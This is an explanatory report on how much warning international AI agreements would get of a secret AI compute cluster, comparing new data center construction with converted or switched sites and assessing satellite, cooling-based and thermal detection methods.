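# Detection Time for Secret AI Clusters: New Data Centers Compared with Repurposed Ones

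## What is a detection window, and which routes to a forbidden cluster are compared?

Companies train and run artificial intelligence in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips with the electricity and cooling they need. New data centers are hard to miss. The Washington Post found hundreds of them spreading over American farmland, shrubland and forest, and thousands more are coming, according to CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says* (2026). The biggest campuses now planned will each draw more than a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Repurposing an existing data center is harder to notice, because its owner can switch the chips from answering customers' questions to training a new model without changing how the site looks from outside.

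A government that signs an agreement limiting AI development will want to know early enough to respond if another signatory is secretly preparing a forbidden *cluster* (a set of AI chips wired together to work on one job). The *detection window* is the time between the first sign an outsider could observe and the moment the cluster is ready for use. It can last for years or almost no time, and much of the difference depends on whether the cheater builds a new site or repurposes an old one.

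A planned campus in West Texas suggests how long the detection window for a new data center can be. The data center developer Crusoe filed plans with state regulators for two buildings at Jayton, each of 759,260 square feet. TechRadar's *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas* (October 2026) gives January 2027 for the start of construction and May 2029 for the opening of the first building, so anyone who reads the filings has about two and a half years' notice. They still won't know who will use the machines, because Crusoe named no customer. A government hiding a cluster probably wouldn't file public plans, but it would still have to construct the buildings.

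### What an agreement might forbid

No agreement of this kind exists, and none seems close. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the United States and China were preparing a dialogue to exchange methods of testing advanced models and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Neither step limits AI training. Donald Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

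Several draft agreements do exist. One of the more detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic, and a run's total measures how much computing went into the model.) Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit on training is strict enough to rule out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the permitted amount of computing.

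Other drafts allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set ban thresholds, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

An agreement could also pause frontier development outright, restricting work by its kind as well as its size. Scher and colleagues partly do this, since they would also restrict research into better AI algorithms. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario offered as a recommendation, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which gives a cheater many chances to cheat.

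Under either kind of rule, a late discovery is much less useful than an early one. Once a model exists, its owner can copy and hide the file, and inspectors cannot undo the training. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, therefore ask for warning signs that are "early and reliable", and by early they mean before the cheater gains any meaningful advantage. This may leave little time. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

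### Chips, megawatts and H100-equivalents

AI chips are processors built for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks run on, with fast memory attached. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). They differ a lot in speed, so researchers count them in *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) divides a chip's total processing performance, a measure from US export rules, by the H100's figure of about 15,800, so a chip with twice the H100's performance counts as two.

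Electricity is the other yardstick, and outsiders can sometimes measure it. *Facility power* is all the power a data center can draw, including for cooling; *IT power* is the part that reaches the computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts Colossus, a cluster belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, at 200,000 AI chips, $7 billion of hardware and about 300 megawatts in March 2025, as much power as 250,000 households use. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten use 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each. They derive this figure from the data sheet of an Nvidia server, so it is nearer to IT power.

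Colossus was the largest known system at the time. By November 2026 its successor, Colossus 2, was the largest, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, which draws on figures from the research group Epoch AI. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading systems got about a third more computing out of each watt every year, so an analyst who measures a site's electricity use and assumes old chips will underestimate its computing power.

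These units let us estimate how fast a cheater could break a limit. Colossus in 2025 had a theoretical peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If we make the reasonable assumption that its chips achieve 40 percent of that in practice, the cluster passes 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours and 10²⁷ in just under five months. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about three days to reach the lower limit and about eight years to reach the higher one. The lower limit therefore leaves almost no time between the start of forbidden work and the violation, while the higher one can leave months or years in addition to the detection window.

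### New build, conversion and switching

A *new build* is a data center on land that had none, with its own buildings, power supply and cooling. Construction takes months to years, and much of it happens outdoors.

*Conversion* means fitting AI chips, power and cooling into an existing building, such as a factory, a cryptocurrency mine or a half-empty data hall, or extending an existing campus. Cryptocurrency mines are obvious candidates because they already have large power connections. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mines of up to 500 megawatts each, which is more than Colossus drew in 2025.

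*Switching* means using chips already running in a data center for work the agreement forbids. It is possible because developers use the same supercomputers to train models and to serve them to customers, as Epoch AI notes in its database of supercomputers.

People often use "repurposing" a data center to mean either conversion or switching. The warning times for the two differ so much that an average would describe neither. Converting a factory requires trucking in chips, transformers and cooling units, and somebody may see the trucks, whereas switching requires bringing in nothing.

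The routes also differ in what inspectors know at the start. A *declared site* is a data center whose existence and owner have been reported under the agreement; an undeclared site is one that nobody has reported. Switching is mostly a danger at declared sites, where the chips are already on a list, while new builds and conversions are mostly a danger when nobody declares them. Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar distinction between monitored chips that escape control and capacity that stays hidden. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sorts its 28 checking methods in a similar way, with one group for covert projects and two others for declared organizations and declared chips.

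### Net warning

Even a long window is no use to people who aren't looking. What counts is how much of it remains once somebody has noticed the sign and confirmed what it means:

**net warning = detection window − time to notice − time to confirm**

In an invented example, a new build has a window of 24 months. Analysts notice the site 5 months after the first sign and need 4 more to establish what it is, which leaves 24 − 5 − 4 = 15 months. If the same analysts work just as fast on a conversion with a window of 6 months, they have 6 − 5 − 4 = −3 months left, which means the cluster has been ready for three months by the time they are sure.

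Governments then have those 15 months to argue over the evidence, demand an inspection and impose sanctions. If that takes a year, only three months remain. A negative detection window isn't always a disaster, because the window closes when the cluster is ready, and the cheater still has to do the forbidden work. That work could occupy a small cluster for years under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but for days at most under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

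The start of the window depends on who is watching. An intelligence agency may hear of a chip order long before a satellite company photographs a cleared field. The sum also applies only if somebody eventually notices, and the probability of that is a separate question.

The idea of a detection window comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, sets its deadlines for noticing a diversion by how long the material takes to become part of a bomb. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001 edition) estimates this at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months if the same material is still in irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The detection goals are one month for unirradiated material that could go into a bomb without further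 enrichment, three months for such material in irradiated form, and a year for material that first needs enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. The figures pessimistically assume that the cheating state has already built its workshops, tested its processes and made every other part of the bomb. The AI equivalent would be a cheater who has the code, the data and the staff, and lacks only the cluster. Even under this assumption, the goals match the conversion times only loosely, since a state that started with metal could in principle finish within 10 days, before the IAEA was due to notice. The IAEA's 2022 edition keeps the conversion times and defines detection time as the time available for detecting a step on the way to a weapon, which is close to what a detection window means here.

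### A building, its chips and their work

Outsiders who "confirm" a suspicion may have learned that a building exists, that it holds AI chips, or what those chips are doing. Good evidence for one is often useless for the next.

Satellite images show a large building with rows of cooling equipment, but it is harder to tell whether AI chips fill it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady load of 10 megawatts could equally come from a cryptocurrency mine, a smelter, a paper mill or a big hospital campus, so electricity records alone can't confirm that a building holds AI chips. It is harder still to tell what the chips are doing, and the building's owner may not be the one who decides. Customers rent many of these machines remotely, so Pilz and colleagues warn against inferring the user from the location. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually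 all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification in a related way. A verifier has to check that declared work is what its owner claims, that the known data centers account for all their computing, and that nobody has a hidden data center. The paper's main sources of evidence are security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It treats satellite images only as a less robust supplement. That seems right for finding out what chips do, but it perhaps slightly undervalues the images for detecting very large new buildings.

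A new build starts as an empty field, so outsiders can work through all of these questions during construction. With a conversion, outsiders have known about the building for years, and the first new sign is the work to fit it out for AI chips. With switching, both the building and the chips may already be on a declared list. Outsiders then only need to find out what the chips are computing, which is very hard without access to the machines or the people who run them.

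## How long does a new AI data center take to build, and what can be seen meanwhile?

The median American data center takes about 18 months to go from land clearing to completion, according to figures from SynMax, a company that follows construction sites by satellite, cited in Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* (August 2026). Other published figures run from 12 to 30 months, partly because they count from different starting points. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline Climate, a data firm, puts typical build times at 12 to 18 months. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives 18 to 30 months, but that includes planning, which satellites can't see.

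### From bare earth to running chips

Stargate Abilene in Texas is one of the best-documented large builds. Its developer is Crusoe, which is also behind the planned Jayton campus. Its eight buildings are full of Oracle's chips, which OpenAI uses. The date below for the start of vertical construction comes from Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The other dates come from the log in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and some are estimates.

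| What an outsider could see | Building and date | Time left before its chips ran |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | Building 1, May 31, 2024 | 16 months |
| The building starts to rise | Building 1, September 2024 | 12 months |
| Roof complete | Building 4, September 26, 2025 | 8 months |
| Chillers in place | Building 1, June 28, 2025 | 3 months |
| Exterior looks finished | Buildings 3 and 4, March 24, 2026 | 2 months |

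Clearing leaves a patch of bare earth that is visible even in free, low-resolution satellite images. Crews then mark out the site and pour foundations. At Abilene all this took a little over three months. According to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), Meta once went from clearing to its first structures in eight weeks (April 27 to June 22, 2025) by putting up climate-controlled tents before the permanent buildings were ready. At this point analysts still have plenty of time, but they have very little certainty that the site will be a data center, because a cleared field could just as easily become a warehouse.

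The Federation of American Scientists suggests that an image of the foundations, taken before the roof goes on, could reveal how many rows of racks (the cabinets that hold the chips) the builders have planned, and so roughly how much computing the hall will hold. The steel frame then shows the full size of the building. Once the roof is on, the walls can follow quickly. At Abilene, crews hung 672 prefabricated panels on each of the first two buildings at 15 to 20 a day, according to the construction magazine ENR, which comes to about five or six weeks if they worked every day.

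After that, most of the work happens indoors, where electricians wire the halls and technicians install racks and network cables. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. This looks a little short. Building 4 at Abilene took about eight months, and at an older site, where clearing began in November 2021, Epoch AI estimates six months for one building and eight for another. The older site isn't a fully independent test of the assumption, because Epoch AI partly inferred the start of operation from the time since the roof went on.

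Meanwhile, crews install the outdoor equipment that marks the building as a data center. Chillers and cooling towers, which remove heat from the chips, look from above like rows of boxes with fans on top. Backup generators stand in lines along the walls, and a substation brings in power from the grid. Together these are fairly distinctive, though any one of them might belong to a factory. Epoch AI counts and measures the cooling units to estimate roughly how much power the computers use. Its *Methodology* reports estimates between 77 and 118 percent of the reference figure at sites where it had one. The method fails on some Amazon buildings, which have no obvious outdoor cooling but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

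The clearest sign comes late. An inspector who waited for a full set of chillers on Building 1 would have had only three months' warning. At Building 3, some chillers were in place eight months before Epoch AI thinks it started running. Power equipment can arrive sooner. Abilene's first substation dates from 2022, two years before the land was cleared, so a large substation beside an empty field may be worth watching.

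Analysts who know exactly where a site is can still misjudge its purpose. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed six buildings from its entry for Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio after an industry expert explained that one was not for AI and the other five did not hold the chips Epoch AI had assumed. The campus's projected capacity fell from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1 million.

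The last stage is commissioning, when engineers test the systems and bring the chips into use. Very little of this shows from above, so analysts look for indirect signs. At Abilene, one clue was that cars were parked in neat rows beside the finished Building 1 while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. In its *Satellite explorer*, Epoch AI judged a building at Huawei's Inner Mongolia campus operational partly from smears of color that moving fans left in the image. Heat is better evidence. In *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, SynMax describes flying a thermal drone over a 50-megawatt building and finding it uniformly cold, although its rooftop cooling was fully installed and a satellite analyst could easily have called it finished.

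Epoch AI itself made this kind of mistake when it estimated that Abilene's third and fourth buildings were running on April 1, 2026. It moved the date to late May after Oracle implied that only the first two were in use. The new date may also be too early, because Cleanview wrote in June, citing a Crusoe press release, that the third and fourth buildings still weren't online.

### The first building and the first gigawatt

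Epoch AI records three dates for each campus. The first is the start of construction, when clearing or building work is first visible, which it checks against satellite images or local permits. The second is first operation, which Epoch AI dates from the earliest sign that the site is drawing power for its computers or, if there is no such sign, from a finished building with cooling and power equipment in place. The third is when facility power reaches 1 gigawatt.

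Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt for the sites Epoch AI was tracking in November 2025. The 1-year figure is somewhat suspect because it was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (November 2026) reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operational in under two years.

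Abilene falls in the middle of the range. Epoch AI puts each building's facility power at 147 megawatts, so the campus needed seven buildings to pass 1 gigawatt. It estimates that the seventh and eighth opened around November 1, 2026, 29 months after the clearing. A year earlier, it had forecast July 2026. Its forecast was also early for the campus Amazon was building for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI expected that campus to reach 1 gigawatt in January 2026, and Cleanview saw it pass that mark in March. Errors of two to four months are reasonable for a construction forecast, but they could take up much of the warning time left once the chillers are visible.

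For an agreement that limits AI, the detection window closes when the first building starts operating, not when the campus reaches a gigawatt. A large campus opens one building at a time, and a cheater doesn't need to wait for the rest. Building 1 at Abilene opened in September 2025, so an inspector who counted on 29 months would have had 16. The building had about 127,000 H100-equivalents, an eighth of the campus's eventual capacity. If its owner had put all of them on one forbidden training run, at 40 percent of their peak speed in the 8-bit arithmetic that most frontier runs use, the run would have passed 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. It would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest of the proposed bans, after just under four months, in January 2026. The last two buildings opened more than nine months later.

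### Ajman

Company announcements are a poor substitute for watching the site. The clearest published example is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, which an analyst writing for the Federation of American Scientists tracked in images over two years.

A picture from May 3, 2024 shows two fenced construction yards with vehicles and storage units. Nobody had announced a project there, and the yards could have been for almost anything. By October 14, the outline of the site was visible, along with a dark strip of disturbed ground that turned out to be the start of a road. Khazna, the developer, announced the project the next day. It correctly said that it had broken ground, and it said the data center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025.

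On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows that the foundations were unfinished and much of the site was still bare. The steel wasn't close to complete until around August, perhaps later. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", though it's hard to see what. The roof was well advanced by mid-November.

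In its April update, Khazna moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, at least 14 months after the original target. If that date holds, outsiders will have had about 26 months to observe construction, from the first disturbed ground to the opening, whereas the original announcement implied less than a year.

Khazna exaggerated its progress, presumably to impress customers. A government with a secret cluster would want to understate its progress, perhaps by admitting to a building but claiming that it was years from completion. Analysts could detect that lie from images just as well, at least until the roof was on.

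### Late projects and faster builds

PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* says the Financial Times reported on April 16, 2026 that almost 40 percent of US data center projects were also at risk of falling behind schedule. The figure came from SynMax, which compares satellite images with permits, company statements and interviews. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* adds that the report covered sites due in 2026 and forecast that major projects would miss their dates by more than three months.

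One of them is a ten-building campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle is having built for OpenAI. It was due in the second half of 2026, but in early April only six plots were clear, and only one of those showed signs of building. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but that 2027 was more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle insisted everything was on schedule. The satellite record supports SynMax's estimate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* dates the clearing to August 2025, so a build of median length would finish around February 2027. The site still had no working capacity in July 2026.

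Sightline Climate's more dramatic claim, that half of the capacity due in 2026 would be late or canceled, is much weaker. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, object that it counts speculative announcements by developers who have often not ordered equipment or secured power. Their own forecast for the capacity the biggest technology companies are building for themselves moved by only about 1 percent in six months. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival dataset and says so openly, but the objection seems right, because a project that never breaks ground is a mistaken announcement rather than a construction delay.

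Despite these delays, construction is getting faster. SynMax studied 138 American projects due in 2025 and found that the median build took five months less than in earlier years. A developer can build faster than its predecessors and still miss the date it promised to investors. The time available for detection depends on how long a project actually takes from clearing to operation, so the delays are less reassuring than they sound, and faster construction leaves less time to detect a site before it operates.

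SynMax also reports that large campuses now go up at least as fast as small data centers. If so, a cheater would gain little time by building a small data center, but large campuses made up 94 percent of the sample, so there were few small ones to compare them with.

Because data centers take a long time to build, an inspector can infer that untouched land is unlikely to hold a large working cluster within the next several months. About half of the projects due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, according to SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026). One forecaster expected 37 gigawatts to open in the US in 2027, but land clearing had not started for about 20 of them by August 4, 2026, so SynMax expects much of that capacity to miss the year.

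### What limits the speed, and whether a government could go faster

Power delays more projects than construction does. Building the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, but the national average wait for power is four years, according to JLL, a property firm cited in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). Developers who generate their own electricity can also face long waits for equipment. Cleanview reports waits of up to seven years for the most efficient type of gas turbine, which is why Crusoe bought turbines derived from jet engines for Abilene. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that one small part for large transformers now takes three to five years to arrive, and that several major manufacturers have already sold the next three to four years of output from their main equipment lines.

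Construction executives also say there are too few electricians and pipe fitters, the trades that the indoor work depends on. This stage can cause long delays. The developer DataOne planned to finish a 50-megawatt building in New Jersey in four months with prefabricated parts. The shell went up quickly, but late deliveries and slow installation of the mechanical and electrical systems stretched the job to 10 or 11 months.

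Permits and local opposition can cause longer delays. Oracle expects to deliver a campus in New Mexico to its customer in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that delivery has slipped to 2029, largely because a state office refused to let the campus's gas pipeline cross public land.

A government that gave a project priority could remove some of these obstacles by waiving permits, taking transformers meant for other customers and bringing in workers from across the country. Crusoe brought in workers this way without any special powers. Thousands of people worked around the clock on Abilene's first two buildings, which opened 12 months after vertical construction began, the fastest time Cleanview has measured. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says such projects could plausibly go substantially faster, and cites Colossus, which xAI reportedly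 got running in 122 days, though inside an old factory.

New builds probably can't match that, but the New Jersey building comes closer than one might expect. Its first 25 megawatts were ready about seven months after DataOne set its schedule. At Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for more than 16,000 H100s, about a thousand times what the strictest draft agreement would allow outside a monitored site. A government with its equipment already in storage might therefore open a modest first building 7 to 12 months after clearing the land. This range is a guess based on a few fast commercial projects, and a much faster build would require the indoor work to go better than it did for DataOne.

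Long waits for transformers and turbines delay a project, but they don't necessarily lengthen the time it is visible to satellites. Large technology companies already order this equipment well before the building goes up, and a patient cheater could store it and leave the land untouched until everything had arrived. Any warning before construction would then have to come from the equipment orders.

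Nearly all of these timings come from American projects that nobody tried to hide. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and most of the sites are in the United States. China may build differently. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe prefabricated data centers as long established there, and Chinese substations are often inside buildings, which removes one of the usual visible signs. Secrecy would also change the timings in ways that nobody has measured, and hiding three thousand workers or a field of chillers would probably slow a project down.

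Secrecy would also make it harder to date the end of the window, when the chips start running. Epoch AI dated Abilene's second building with the help of a state filing, and its fifth and sixth from remarks on an Oracle earnings call. A secret builder would provide neither kind of evidence. Analysts could still watch the land being cleared and the steel and roof going up, but their estimate of the end date might be off by several months.

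## How soon can satellites find a site that nobody has announced?

Once an analyst has a reason to look at a field, satellites can usually show within a week or two that clearing has started. Finding an unannounced data center somewhere in a large country is much harder, because for the first several months it looks like any other building site.

Analysts reconstructed the timelines of Abilene and Ajman after learning where the sites were. An inspector looking for a secret site won't have an announcement to start from.

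Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would use satellites to find hidden computing capacity, more than would use any other method.

### Resolution and revisit time

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 meters, which is enough to show a large building but not its equipment. The Ajman data center has a footprint of 100,000 square meters, so it fills about a thousand pixels, and an analyst can see the bare earth, the outline and later the roof. Even a big cooling fan, 5.5 meters across, is smaller than one pixel. The Federation of American Scientists says that analysts need 50-centimeter images to identify a data center's equipment, which have 400 pixels for each Sentinel-2 pixel. The small fans on air-cooled chillers are clear only at about 30 centimeters or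 better.

Sentinel-2 takes low-resolution images of most of the planet every week, according to *AI in Satlas*, which describes a project by the nonprofit institute Ai2 to map the Earth with AI. Detection speed depends on the *revisit time*, the interval between two usable images of the same place, which clouds can lengthen. Suppose half of the weekly images are cloudy and the weather in one week is unrelated to the weather in the next. A usable image then arrives every two weeks on average, and there is a 1 in 16 chance that the next four are all useless. A gap of a month hardly matters for a building that takes 16 months to build. Radar satellites can also fill the gap, because they can take images through clouds and at night (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*).

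High-resolution images are much more sporadic. Epoch AI has five for Google's site in Omaha, where clearing began in November 2021, and the latest is from May 2026. Cost may explain some of this. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, so imaging the whole country once would cost over $140 million even at the lowest price, and the images would be out of date within months. A government could afford that, and it may have its own satellites, but somebody would still have to examine the images.

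A cheaper way to search is to look for newly cleared land in free satellite images, then buy sharp images of the suspicious places. Epoch AI did something similar in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in the county. Its researchers scanned images of the county by eye, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. This worked quickly, but they knew the county, the owner and the owner's usual design. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, and a secret builder could choose an unfamiliar design.

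Researchers have also found sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft data centers they came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio. A secret data center is probably more likely to be found if it is near a well-known one.

### Recognizing a data center

Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together. Unlike the cooling units, the generators have no fans, and some have exhaust stacks. An American substation looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the main hall is usually the largest building in the area and often has a flat, pale roof. A similar building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

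An analyst can still go wrong. The substation may serve the factory next door, and a site's main power plant may be miles away.

A bigger problem is that the most distinctive equipment arrives late. If construction followed Abilene's schedule, an analyst who relied on chillers would recognize an unannounced data center only three to eight months before it was ready, even if she had noticed the cleared land on the first day. Until then, she could tell little more than that a large project was under construction.

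### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so analysts can roughly estimate how much power a site's computers can draw from the size of its cooling system. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team focuses on cooling because they often have little other information about power.

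Epoch AI's method starts from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. These show how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. An analyst identifies the units in an image, counts them, and calculates:

**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

Epoch AI calculates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. The increase allows for heat from things other than computers, such as lighting and power supplies.

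One building at Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, Epoch AI estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Most estimates are less accurate than this. The specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice, and thinks that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4. An analyst also has to recognize the type of equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

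According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it is difficult to work out the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from satellite images. In its own study, the Federation accepts that images can't show what is inside a building, but argues that they are still good for verifying construction and making broad estimates of capacity. It concedes that they are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch.

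Heim and Pilz seem right about chip types. Figures from Epoch AI imply that each of Abilene's eight buildings has about 103 megawatts of IT power and 127,000 H100-equivalents. Older chips would do much less computing with the same electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts 100,000 actual H100s at about 130 megawatts. If we add the 14 percent that Epoch AI allows for other computer equipment, 103 megawatts would run about 70,000 of them. The same building with the same chillers could therefore hold either 70,000 or 127,000 H100-equivalents, and satellite images couldn't show which.

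On power, the two sides are partly discussing different quantities. Chillers show how much power a site could use, whereas Heim and Pilz asked how much it actually uses. Epoch AI says average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

These errors don't matter much for finding secret sites, because the strictest draft agreement forbids an undeclared building whether it holds 70,000 H100-equivalents or 127,000. They matter more when inspectors check whether a declared site holds more chips than its owner reported. The difficulty of finding sites from scratch, which the Federation concedes, is a much bigger obstacle to a search.

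### How much outsiders have found

Epoch AI's database gives some idea of how much outsiders can locate. In November 2025 its sites held an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, 404 Media reported. The November 2026 figure is 45 percent, but Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval is wide, at 30 to 78 percent. The database covers 96 data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

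These percentages are the share that Epoch AI has located, and the rest isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI mostly starts with the biggest sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. Most of the missing 55 percent is presumably in ordinary commercial data centers that Epoch AI hasn't covered yet.

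The rise from 15 to 45 percent is also weak evidence that satellites could find a secret site. Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from the news, a company announcement, social media or someone else's database before checking satellite images, and few of the owners were trying to hide their sites.

### One secret site among a thousand

Suppose a country has 1,000 large building sites, and one of them is a secret data center. An analyst examines images of every site. She has a 95 percent chance of flagging the secret site and a 2 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. These figures are invented and probably optimistic.

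On average she wrongly flags about 20 of the 999 ordinary sites, so her list has about 21 entries. The chance that any one of them is the secret data center is 0.95 ÷ 20.93, or about 4.5 percent. If the country had 10,000 building sites, the list would have about 201 entries and the chance would fall to about 0.5 percent.

No government could accuse another of cheating on evidence like that, but it could look more closely. If a second test, using sharper images, were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, a site that both tests flagged would have about a 69 percent chance of being the secret data center. Requiring both tests to flag a site would mean missing the secret one almost 10 percent of the time. In practice the mistakes would probably be related, because both tests might miss a data center that looks like a warehouse.

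Inspections would settle the matter, and Baker and colleagues think that satellite and infrared images are especially useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites. If one team needs two weeks per site, it needs 42 weeks for all 21, while five teams could finish in 10. When clearing began at Abilene, 16 months were left, which is enough time for even a single team. If the analyst has to wait for the chillers, she has three to eight months, and a single team may be too slow. But a false-alarm rate of 2 percent is hardly plausible when the images show only bare earth, so starting at that stage would probably mean a longer list of sites to inspect.

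An agreement could make the search easier by requiring countries to declare their ordinary data centers as well as the ones for AI. Any undeclared building with rows of chillers and generators would then be suspicious, whatever it held. The number of sites might be manageable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, although there must be many more now. It also warns that some data centers run classified government networks, so inspecting them may be politically difficult.

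Software could do the first pass through the images. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection of data centers "primarily conceptual at present", because a developer would need many training images and a model that can tell data centers from other industrial buildings. Epoch AI's database provides only 96 sites as examples. Automated mapping in general is further along. Ai2 has trained models on 302 million labels in 137 categories and already uses AI to produce monthly maps from Sentinel-2 images, although it says that even humans find these images difficult to interpret.

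Somebody could plausibly train a decent data center detector soon, and an intelligence agency may already have one. Reducing its false alarms would help more than reducing the number of secret sites it misses. In the example above, a detector that never missed a secret site would raise the 4.5 percent only to 4.8 percent, while one that halved the false alarms would raise it to 8.7 percent.

### Heat

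SynMax used a drone to check whether a finished building was running. Satellites with infrared cameras can attempt the same check from orbit, because working chillers and transformers are warm. Landsat-8, a public satellite, has a thermal resolution of 100 meters, so one pixel covers a hectare. The British company SatVu sells thermal images at 3.5 meters. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that these images can show which parts of a campus are active and can detect a site's start of operations days or weeks before its owner announces it.

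There are reasons for caution about these claims. SatVu made them in January 2026, after the camera on its first satellite, HotSat-1, had failed and before it launched HotSat-2 on March 30. Its advertised monitoring "regardless of weather" is hard to believe because cloud often blocks thermal images. The "up to 20 revisits a day" that DataCentreNews UK mentions would come from a future constellation of satellites.

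SatVu's main public example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Payload, a space industry newsletter, reports that HotSat-1 took it before the camera failed. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale has a mine that uses 700 megawatts, although SatVu didn't say which facility was in the picture. Both articles relied on material from SatVu, so neither is an independent test. The Federation of American Scientists thinks useful signatures would probably be visible at 3.5-meter resolution, but leaves thermal imaging to future research.

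The Rockdale image shows that a satellite can pick up the heat of a large computing site, but not that an analyst could tell bitcoin mining from AI, which an inspector would need to do.

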